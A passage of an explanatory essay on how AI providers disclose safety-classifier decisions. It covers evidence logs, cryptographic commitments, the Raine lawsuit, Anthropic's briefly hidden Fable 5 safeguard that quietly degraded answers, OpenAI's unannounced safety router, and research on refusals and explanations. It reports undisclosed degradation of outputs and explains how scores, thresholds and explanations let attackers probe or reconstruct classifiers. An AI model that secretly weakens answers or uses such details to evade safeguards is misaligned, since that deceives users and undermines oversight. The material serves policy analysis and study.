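| The models that ran, in order | A list of attempts, with the amount of text each one processed |
| Whether an earlier flag decided the model | Developers can work it out from the list of attempts |
| Account signals that affected the decision | No documented field |
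| What the user saw | Nothing, because the developer's own software decides what to show |

The list of attempts is the most useful item because it can establish that the stronger model declined and a weaker one answered. The explanation is much weaker evidence. Anthropic warns that the explanation's text "is not stable" and tells developers to display it but not to build software that depends on the wording. If the programmer and a colleague got differently worded explanations, a lawyer could not infer from this that the system had treated them differently.

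Some evidence may be lost before anyone considers a lawsuit. When a classifier stops an answer partway, Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, which may be what triggered the classifier. If the developer asked to receive the answer all at once and a fallback model takes over, the response omits that text altogether. The memory that sends later requests in a conversation straight to the weaker model lasts only about an hour.

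Anthropic may store more than it returns, and a court could order it to produce what it has. But keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on users' privacy. A possible compromise is to follow the routing memory, in which Anthropic stores a hash (a short code calculated from the conversation) and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages themselves. A provider could similarly keep the hash, the score and the version number for years. If the programmer had saved her text, the court could calculate its hash and check that it matched the stored one. This would work only if she could reproduce the input exactly, including any instructions her software had added.

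### Safety scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Safety scores have already appeared in a lawsuit, though the claim there was that the system failed to intervene. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems scored every message and image he sent but never stopped a conversation. According to the complaint, the systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored over 50% and 23 over 90%, and the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

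These numbers may be strong evidence that OpenAI could have known of the danger, but they leave out much of the record a court would need. If the figures are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag must have been below 50%. The complaint's account of the scores doesn't give the threshold or the classifier's version.

The date of the scoring also matters. The complaint attributes the last image's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. Scores from OpenAI's logs would show what its system recorded at the time. If someone ran the messages through the API after his death, the scores would be a reconstruction, perhaps by a newer version of the tool. OpenAI's lawyers could then argue that the company never saw those scores.

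The last image, which according to the complaint showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0%. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that the tool detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Both figures could be correct, because a tool with high average accuracy can still fail completely in one case.

Context is also in dispute. The complaint says that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, passed 100% of OpenAI's tests on self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when the tests used longer conversations. An expert who ran one of Raine's messages on its own might see the safeguards work and wrongly conclude that they had worked in the original conversation.

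In its answer, OpenAI relies on other parts of the same chat history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that a "full reading" shows ChatGPT did not cause the teen's death, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The counts of flags and referrals can both be accurate, so the court will need the complete record, not just the parts each side selects.

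State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026. A state that claims a product was unsafe for the public has to prove how the product tended to behave, so it would want flag rates and missed warnings across many users. It could use one teenager's log only as an example.

Courts can order companies to keep their logs, but usually only after a dispute has begun. In May 2025, in copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep saving new chats ended that September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Those orders covered the text of chats. A similar order could preserve the programmer's request, but it couldn't recover a score that the provider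 never stored.

### Committing to a secret rule in advance

A log is good evidence only if the company can't rewrite it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes preventing such changes with a cryptographic commitment, which works like leaving a sealed envelope with a witness. The company can't change the contents afterwards, and nobody else can read them until the company opens the envelope.

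In the programmer's case, the provider would put the classifiers' weights, the rule for combining their scores, the threshold of 0.50 and a long random number into a file, then publish the file's hash with the date. If it later changed the threshold to 0.51, the new file's hash would not match the published one, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. If the provider published a hash of the threshold alone, an attacker could instantly hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

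The provider would commit to each flagged request and its score in the same way. In a dispute, it would give the files to a judge or an appointed assessor, who would check the hashes and redo the calculation in confidence. Kroll and colleagues also describe using a zero-knowledge proof, with which the provider could prove that the rule it had committed to produced a flag when applied to her request, without showing anyone the rule.

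Such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers. A proof for the probe would still take fairly little computing, because the probe is only a weighted sum. But the probe's inputs are the main model's activations, and proving that those were correct would mean proving a very large calculation. For now, having an assessor open the files is more practical.

Random choices need an extra step, because a dishonest organization could keep drawing random numbers until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US diversity visa lottery, in which applicants have to trust that the government's computer made a fair draw. Software produces random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The organization would commit to a secret seed before the draw, then combine it with a number it doesn't control, such as the result of a later public lottery.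 The organization could not steer the outcome, and an assessor who knew both numbers could repeat the draw.

An AI provider could treat sampling the same way, so that an assessor could regenerate the reply that the classifier scored, but saving the original reply would be simpler. Regenerating it would work only if the arithmetic were repeatable. On ordinary software, the assessor might use the right seed and still get a different reply because the server was busier on the day of the request.

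A commitment proves that the provider had a particular rule at a particular time, but not that the rule was sensible. It also doesn't stop the provider from recording a false score. To detect one, an assessor would have to run the saved text through the saved classifier and check whether the score is near 0.62. The provider could make a later substitution harder by sending the programmer the hash of her record with the notice. If it gave the court a different record two years later, that record wouldn't match the hash she had kept.

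## Does disclosure make safeguards easier to defeat?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it described most of the new safeguards in a launch post. It said it would send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model) to a weaker model, and promised to tell users each time. It disclosed another safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. That safeguard covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as help designing AI chips or systems for training a model across many machines.

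Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage on his blog. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or slightly adjust its weights. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

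Even with those percentages, a few customers could be heavily affected. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of their answers. But AI developers probably send more than their share of the traffic. If they sent 1% of it, Anthropic would be weakening 3% of their answers.

Researchers and developers began protesting within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", as Goldman reported. The next day Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and software developers would receive a reason, according to Fortune (2026). By June 11 Anthropic had rewritten the passage and recorded the change in its *System Card* (2026). On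 June 12 it suspended Fable 5 because of the export controls, so the visible version had barely started running.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (reproduced in a second post by Willison, 2026). Making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and with very few false positives.

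Disclosure can make safeguards easier to defeat. Someone who is told that a safeguard changed the output knows the attempt failed and can try again. Without that notice, they may take a poor answer for the model's best and give up. To withstand repeated attempts, the provider has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

At a threshold of 0.70, the invented service from the first section catches 80 of 100 harmful requests and flags 99 harmless ones. If the provider started sending notices, and people with bad intentions learned enough from them to lower their requests' scores by 0.20, the provider would need a threshold of 0.50 to catch the same 80. It would then flag 297 harmless requests, three times as many as before.

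But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. If each of the 99 users whose answers are weakened without notice wastes three hours, they lose 297 hours in total. If each of the 297 users who see a notice loses ten minutes, they lose about 50 hours. Hiding the safeguard would be better for harmless users only if each hidden weakening wasted less than half an hour.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives, because the people it affected would not have known to complain. The company's argument was mainly about speed. Its biology safeguard was visible from the start and very broad, but Anthropic narrowed it within two months. A visible safeguard may therefore need to be broad only until the provider can improve it.

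### Results that researchers couldn't trust

The strongest objection came from people who use the model for research. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, said he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. If a researcher asks why a training run keeps failing and gets a useless answer, the researcher's idea may be bad, the model may not be good enough, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. Without knowing which, the researcher might abandon a good idea or publish a false comparison.

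Hiding a safeguard affects many more people than the safeguard itself does, because everyone in the field then has reason to doubt every poor answer, including the great majority that Anthropic never changed. If Anthropic labels every switch to a weaker model, a researcher who sees no label knows that the stronger model answered.

Visible interventions make test results easier to interpret, as one of Anthropic's own tests shows. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although they are the same underlying model. Anthropic could explain the gap because safeguards had sent 20.9% of Fable's attempts to Opus 4.8. If the safeguards had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score.

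Weakening a model from the inside can also go wrong. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. A user who saw such a failure would have had no reason to suspect that a safeguard had caused it.

Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. A notice does not address that complaint. Lambert, by contrast, had asked why Anthropic didn't use an ordinary classifier for AI research. He praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

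### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI had a similar dispute with its users nine months earlier. On September 2, 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

On September 27 a user published evidence that ChatGPT was already switching models for some prompts. Telemetry, the technical data the app exchanges with OpenAI's servers, included the name of an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety" (lex-au, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*). The Decoder reported that the same analysis found harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona often triggered the switch.

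Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a category much broader than acute distress. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". Telling people only when they ask helps only those who already suspect something. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying subscribers were also angry that they couldn't turn the router off.

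Some users saw labels that named the model that had answered but didn't explain why it was used. One complained on OpenAI's forum that replies were marked "GPT-5 used" after they had chosen GPT-4o (*GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*). The Decoder reported that when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 that November, users cited replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini".

OpenAI's router sent people to a model that OpenAI thought would handle the conversation better, whereas Anthropic's hidden safeguard made the answer worse on purpose. Few of the people affected by the router were attackers, so fear of probing was a weaker reason for secrecy. It was still a reason, because someone in danger who preferred GPT-4o might have learned to word messages to avoid being switched.

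Notice to users has since improved unevenly. In October 2025, OpenAI changed the model that received these conversations but still named it only when users asked, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In May 2026, it introduced short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which can make ChatGPT more cautious in a later one. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the summaries, does not mention notifying users when this happens.

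OpenAI is more open about cybersecurity and biology. In February 2026, a programmer who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, found from his logs that GPT-5.2 was answering (*Ask HN* (2026)). A forum user quoted OpenAI's plan to tell people when its cybersecurity checks had rerouted them (*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*). On its help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that users of its coding tool see a message while an extra safety check runs. They can wait or retry with a less capable model, and the tool "will not silently switch models" through that control. OpenAI also warns that many risky requests can lead to checks on everything an account sends.

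OpenAI and Anthropic both openly notify users when safeguards intervene in cybersecurity and biology, where the companies have the most reason to fear determined attackers. That makes it hard to argue that notice alone is too dangerous.

### People who adapt to known rules

Economists and computer scientists have studied how people respond when they know the rule used to judge them. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and each person then decides whether changing their data to satisfy it is worthwhile. The institution can anticipate that response when choosing its rule.

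In the car loan example from the section on credit, the lender approves anyone with at least 200 points. Suppose a loan is worth $300 to an applicant, and faking an improvement costs $20 a point. Anyone up to 15 points short of the limit will cheat. The lender can respond by raising the limit to 215, so that cheating is no longer worthwhile for anyone whose true score is below 200. But an applicant with a true score of 205, who qualified under the old limit without cheating, now has to spend $200 on faking ten points to get the loan.

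In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues call this the social burden. They proved that, in their model, any gain to the institution from a stricter rule increases the burden on people who deserve to pass. Anthropic's wider visible safeguards work the same way. When attackers reword their requests, the provider widens its margin, and programmers with legitimate requests then have to reword theirs too.

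Secrecy isn't always better in these models. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues studied people who don't know the rule and try to work it out from what happened to others. The institution can then make more mistakes than if it had published the rule, because it can no longer predict how people will respond. They call this difference in error the "price of opacity" and give conditions under which publishing is better.

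*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues, describes a large field experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how an app classified them from their phone use. Rules that took account of how hard each behavior was to fake worked better than ordinary ones, even when participants knew the rule. A safety provider could similarly rely more on signals that are hard to fake, such as a verified employer, and less on wording, which is easy to change.

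### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Each explanation also reveals a little about the model behind it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed how quickly these details can add up in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). If a score comes from a weighted sum of factors, an outsider can work out the formula with just one more exact score than there are unknown weights. For a lender that uses four factors, the scores from five suitably chosen applications would be enough.

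Explanations can reveal more than scores. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) examines explanations that state how strongly a model's output responds to each input. If the model is a simple weighted sum, one such explanation reveals every weight. Reconstructing more complex models took far fewer queries with the paper's methods than with methods that used only the models' predictions. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) found that counterfactual explanations also let outsiders build close copies of a model with few queries.

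Safety classifiers that read free text are much larger than these models, so nobody could copy one from five explanations. But an attacker needs only one harmful request that passes, so the amount of information in each reply still matters. A notice limited to "flagged" or "not flagged" carries at most one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question). A score from 0 to 1, given to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits.

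### Credit scores and fraud scores

Credit scoring has remained useful despite a good deal of disclosure. Besides the reasons that US lenders must give, Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, publishes rough weights, including about 35% for payment history and about 30% for amounts owed. As with the car loan, most ways of improving a score also make a person a safer borrower.

Publishing a credit-scoring factor has helped some borrowers cheat. A person added to someone else's credit card as an authorized user could benefit from that account's history, and companies began selling strangers a place on accounts with good histories. In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next score would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would also have hurt spouses and others who shared a card honestly, and in 2008 the company decided to keep counting these accounts but screen out abuse.

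Fraud detection is a closer comparison because it also targets people who intend harm. Richard Bolton and David Hand, in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), noted that publishing detailed descriptions of detection methods would help criminals evade them. Card companies keep their rules secret, but they often text a customer as soon as they block a payment and ask whether it was genuine. They have evidently decided that the benefit of alerting customers outweighs the risk of giving a thief useful information.

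American banks that report a suspicious transaction to the government are not allowed to tell the customer, because a warning could ruin an investigation. An AI provider could claim a similar exception to disclosure for a report to the police. The exception would be harder to justify for a weakened answer, because the customer may rely on that answer.

### From the label to the threshold

How much disclosure helps an attacker depends on what the provider discloses. The table applies five levels to the programmer's request.

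| Level | What she would be told | Use to her | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention occurred | "Opus 4.8 answered this." | She knows to check the answer | He knows that his attempt failed |
| Category | "Cyber" | She knows roughly what the concern was | Little, because he knows what he asked for |
| Deciding passage | "A comment in your crash report" | She can remove it | He learns what to change |
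| Score | 0.62 | Little | He can tell whether a change helped |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Little | Little by itself, but with scores it gives him a target |

The case for telling users that a safety system changed an output is strong. Attackers can often recognize a weakened answer by testing it, and organized attackers can compare it with answers from other accounts. A programmer who trusts the service is more likely to be fooled. Safeguards can also be hard to defeat even when they are visible. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal way around Fable 5's classifiers, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one.

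Naming the category adds little risk in most cases. The risk would be greater if the flag came from something the attacker didn't know the provider was watching, such as a pattern across several accounts. OpenAI gives developers the error code "cyber_policy" and says that it limits access when suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds", but it doesn't say what the thresholds are (OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*).

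Whether to disclose the deciding passage is the hardest question, because the passage helps an attacker as well as the programmer. A provider could name the file without quoting the passage, or show the passage only to people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI already run programs for verified security professionals. An attacker might still get into such a program, but would risk losing a verified account with every attempt.

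Scores and thresholds are easier to withhold because they would barely help the programmer. But keeping the threshold secret achieves little if the provider reveals scores. If a request scoring 0.49 passes and one scoring 0.51 doesn't, the threshold must lie between them.

### Three motives for secrecy

A provider that withholds details "for safety reasons" may be trying to prevent misuse, protect its trade secrets or hold back competitors. Each motive justifies keeping different information from users.

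Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold the classifier's scores and sometimes the passage that led to its decision. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold the classifier's weights and training data, which a competitor could copy, but not to hide which model wrote an answer. A regulator or court can examine the protected details in confidence.

In Fable's case, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. This safety reason also justifies slowing down Anthropic's competitors. The company pointed out that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and one heading in its system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic probably had both safety and competitive motives and that both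 were legitimate, but he called the original policy a serious mistake.

Even if both motives are legitimate, they don't justify hiding the intervention. A company can openly refuse to help a competitor. Secrecy adds only the chance that the competitor will waste time on bad answers, and a student or safety researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake can waste time on them too.

Requiring the provider to say what harm each disclosure would do is one way to separate the motives. The Dutch appeal judges did this when they let X hide the exact times of automated actions but not its content labels. Anthropic could probably show that revealing scores would help people misuse its model. It would have had more trouble showing that a notice about AI development would do so, since it agreed to give that notice within a day.

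### Measuring the cost of each level

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much each level of disclosure weakens a deployed safety system. The June change to Fable 5 can't provide one, because Anthropic suspended the model almost immediately and brought it back with a new cyber classifier.

A provider could measure whether disclosure makes safeguards easier to defeat by paying skilled testers to seek forbidden help and randomly assigning them to different levels of disclosure. All testers would agree beforehand that the system might mislead them, so that one group could receive no notice when an output was changed. The provider would record how often each group succeeds and how much time and money each success takes.

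Suppose three groups of testers each make 200 attempts to defeat a safeguard. Those who see only a label succeed 10 times, those who also see the category 11 times, and those who see the deciding passage 24 times. Revealing the passage raised the success rate from 5% to 12%, and the true increase is probably between about 2 and 12 percentage points. The rate was only half a point higher with the category than with the label alone, but with so few attempts the true increase could be almost 5 points. If the measured rates stayed the same, ruling out an increase of more than 2 points from showing the category would take about 1,700 attempts per group.

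The provider could then express the result as a number of extra false positives. It would lower the threshold for the group that sees the passage until that group's success rate fell back to 5%, then count how many more harmless requests the system flagged. It would also test separate groups of ordinary programmers with harmless requests, recording how many get a correct answer at each level of disclosure and how long they take. Revealing the passage might be worthwhile if it added 150 false flags a day and let 250 wrongly flagged users fix their requests, but not if it helped only 20 of them.

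The testers would need several weeks and permission to share what they learn, because real attackers exchange information. The provider should retrain its classifier during the test, as it would in practice, to see how quickly the testers' knowledge goes out of date. An outside assessor could check the work in confidence and publish only the rates, from which an attacker could learn very little about how to succeed.

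## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Telling the programmer which passage led to the flag can justify extra false positives only if it helps her. It might help her understand what happened, correct her request, challenge the flag successfully, or learn how much to trust the service. Researchers have studied most of these benefits, though seldom with AI safety systems, and many of their studies measure only whether people liked the explanation.

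### What people think of a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight chatbot replies. Participants got a question and a harmless or malicious motive to imagine, then rated the reply on seven-point scales. Each reply was a full answer, a partial answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, or a refusal that suggested a safer topic.

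Flat refusals got the worst ratings, especially for helpfulness and satisfaction. Refusals with a reason did somewhat better, mainly because the chatbot seemed more open about its decision. Partial answers had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

But the partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. They were much like the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, which angered users when they found out. Participants also had no real problem to solve, so their ratings can't show whether a vague answer would have helped someone trying to fix a crash.

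Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied the effects of repeated refusals. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. Some refusals included a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted. The table gives average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

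| Refusals among 18 replies | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase in the second row was too small to be statistically significant. The situation of a security tester who triggers a classifier several times a day is probably closer to the one in that row, so better wording may do little for the people who are refused most often. These refusals were also for lack of knowledge, and users might react worse to "This could enable cyber harm" because it sounds like an accusation.

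Participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to what a provider should do. The programmer, for example, might be happier with the weaker model's tidy, wrong answer than with an honest refusal.

### Removed posts on Reddit

Content moderation offers better evidence on understanding and correction, because researchers can see what people do next. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit remove many posts and sometimes tell the writer why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Of these, 37% didn't understand why their post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair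 and to post again.

Explanations may also help people avoid having another post removed. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that users who got explanations had lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. But the explanations were not randomly assigned, and moderators may have been more likely to give them to users who seemed willing to learn.

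It's also unclear what those users learned. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, point out that people who stay active after an explanation may be following the rules or may have found a way around them. The difference hardly matters on a cooking forum, but it matters to an AI provider, which could be dealing with either a programmer who has fixed a request or an attacker who has disguised one.

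Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit users received from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to comply, meaning that the user neither largely stopped posting nor kept having posts removed. The average likelihood was 87.8% for formatting mistakes and 76.5% for harmful or illegal content. Users complied more often after messages from bots than after messages from people, perhaps because a bot's message feels less like a personal judgment.

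Longer messages were associated with more resistance, particularly when the content was harmful, while messages that explained causes were associated with less. Length may not have caused the resistance, because moderators may write more to the worst offenders. Still, the results give some support for the 50-word automatic notice over a staff member's longer letter.

Explanations can also affect people other than their recipients. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found that Reddit users who saw explanations addressed to others went on to post more. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so an AI provider would have to publish examples of wrongly flagged requests to get a similar effect.

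### Stock phrases in the EU database

Reddit's moderators choose when to explain their decisions, but the DSA requires platforms to explain theirs and to send a copy of each statement of reasons to a public database. The database shows what can happen when a company has to do this millions of times a day.

Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined about 131 million of these statements. Platforms cited their own terms of service, rather than any law, in 99.8% of them. Google Shopping filled in the field for the facts of the case with the same paragraph 99.5% of the time, listing the kinds of information the company takes into account, such as product data and website quality. TikTok wrote "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content and one for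 accounts.

AliExpress did better. For example, it told one seller that the brand name chosen for a product was wrong. A large company can therefore give specific reasons automatically, at least when the rule is simple and the system can identify which rule it applied.

The database may make the notices look less informative than they are. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, platforms submit their statements without personal data, so the user's own copy may contain more. But X's messages to Mekić were just as uninformative.

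The form also encourages vague answers. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that platforms must choose one of 17 categories, one of which covers any other violation of the platform's terms. Because every broken rule is also a violation of the terms, a platform can nearly always choose that category truthfully. The official list even places nudity and age restrictions under it, although other categories cover similar subjects. An AI provider that writes its own list of reasons should therefore require its system to use the most specific one that fits.

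Better forms may not be enough. In 2025 the EU introduced standard templates for the summary reports that platforms publish alongside the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first of these reports with 630 million database entries from eight social networks. All eight networks had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some published reports that conflicted with their database entries. If AI providers had to file a reason for every flag, a regulator could similarly end up with many records that it can't easily check.

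### Credit reasons that change nothing

A specific reason can still be useless to someone who wants a different result. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested this in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* using three public credit datasets. They trained models to approve or refuse applicants, then worked out which changes each refused person could make and whether those changes would lead to approval.

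In a dataset of 5,842 applicants from the credit-scoring company FICO, 41.0% of those a simple scoring model refused could have got approval by changing a single factor. Another 36.8% would have had to change at least two together, and the remaining 22.2% could not have got approval whatever they did.

The researchers then used SHAP, an attribution method that many lenders rely on, to list the four most important factors in each refusal. In 77.3% of cases, changing any one of the four alone would not have changed the result. For the same kind of model, the figure was 46.8% on the largest dataset (about 120,000 people) and 100% on the smallest. Even a factor that could change the result might mislead the applicant. A more complex model would have approved one person with a monthly income of $4,100 only if it fell by at least $581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit,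 could have qualified by cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%.

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by their responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one factor that would lead to approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans and no guarantor, and the model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions would lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always would, so it scores 1 and the lender would list it first.

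The programmer's short notice passes this test, because deleting either passage it names would get her request through. But suppose the threshold were 0.40 instead of 0.50. Deleting only the request for the crash file would leave a score of 0.41, and deleting only the stranger's comment would leave 0.47, so neither would be enough. Deleting both would get her request through, with a score of 0.38. Her notice should then state that she needs to delete both, which a list of principal reasons doesn't do.

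This research measures only whether reasons help people get a different result. But a reason people can't change, such as their age, can still help them contest the decision.

### Empty reasons and misplaced trust

Explanations can also make people trust a system more, which is a benefit only if the system deserves it. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a researcher asked to go ahead of people in line at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. For a larger job, the empty reason worked no better than no reason.

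Researchers call empty explanations placebic, after the placebo pills in drug trials. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several studies that used them with computer systems. In one, empty reasons raised users' trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real reasons did. Other studies found limits, including one in which empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.

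*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which explanations never raised users' reported trust. For a classifier of middling accuracy, explanations that poorly matched how it worked lowered trust significantly, while more faithful ones did not, so at least some users could apparently tell that something was wrong.

It is harder for explanations to help people who can't check the answer. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants had to judge whether an AI's answers were correct without being able to check them. Showing them the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterwards could make wrong answers harder to detect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) compared dishonest systems with honest ones and found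 that explanations can also make a dishonest system more convincing.

In the false-trust experiment, participants had the least misplaced trust when they saw points both for and against an answer, and they were still good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A safety notice could similarly state that the programmer's request for a crash file counted toward the flag but her question about the memory error did not. That would show her where the case against her was weak, which she could use in a challenge.

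None of these studies used safety notices, so the size of the effect for such notices is unknown. But the programmer is in much the same position as participants who couldn't check an answer, because she can't see the classifiers. If most users accept a notice, that is no evidence that it is true, so the provider still has to test whether its explanations are faithful.

### Appeals and reversals

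Explaining a decision does not change it. An appeal can correct a mistake even if the user never learns the cause, as long as someone with the authority to reverse the decision reviews it.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, people whose accounts have been banned can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, and the company's safeguards team can then investigate. The table compares the latest totals, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with the company's published figures for the previous half-year and those in its *Platform Security* (2025).

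| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of accounts, but the totals don't show which. They also cover every kind of ban, including bans for creating an account from an unsupported location, so many of the bans have nothing to do with a safety classifier.

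The success rate of appeals also isn't the rate of wrongful bans. If 10.6% of all bans in early 2026 had been mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and some people with a good case surely gave up or never tried. The figures come close to establishing only 42,000 mistakes, the bans that were reversed.

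The totals also don't show whether a better explanation helps people win appeals. Anthropic could find out by comparing how often appeals succeed when users got a specific reason for their ban and when they got a general one. It would have to compare bans of the same kind, since specific reasons may be easiest to give in the clearest cases.

The programmer has no similar way to appeal her single flag. She can press the feedback button, but she will probably have reworded her question or asked another model before anyone reads her complaint. General advice may help her more. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for developers using an older model, lists possible causes of false positives, including encoded text, hexadecimal sequences and long, complicated instructions. Crash reports usually give memory addresses in hexadecimal, so a developer who pasted one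 into a request could have set off a filter meant for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anyone could read the list before sending a request, and Anthropic didn't have to investigate individual cases to provide it.

Other routes, such as the verification programs for security professionals, let people prove something about themselves. OpenAI also estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18 and restricts the accounts of those it believes are minors. Adults misjudged as minors can restore full access by verifying their age. This would help them much more than an explanation of the mistake, although they may object to sending a company their photograph or identity document.

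Verification works best for people with formal credentials. A tester at a large security firm can provide an employer's name and a work address, but a student, a hobbyist or a volunteer who maintains free software may do the same harmless work without any comparable proof.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

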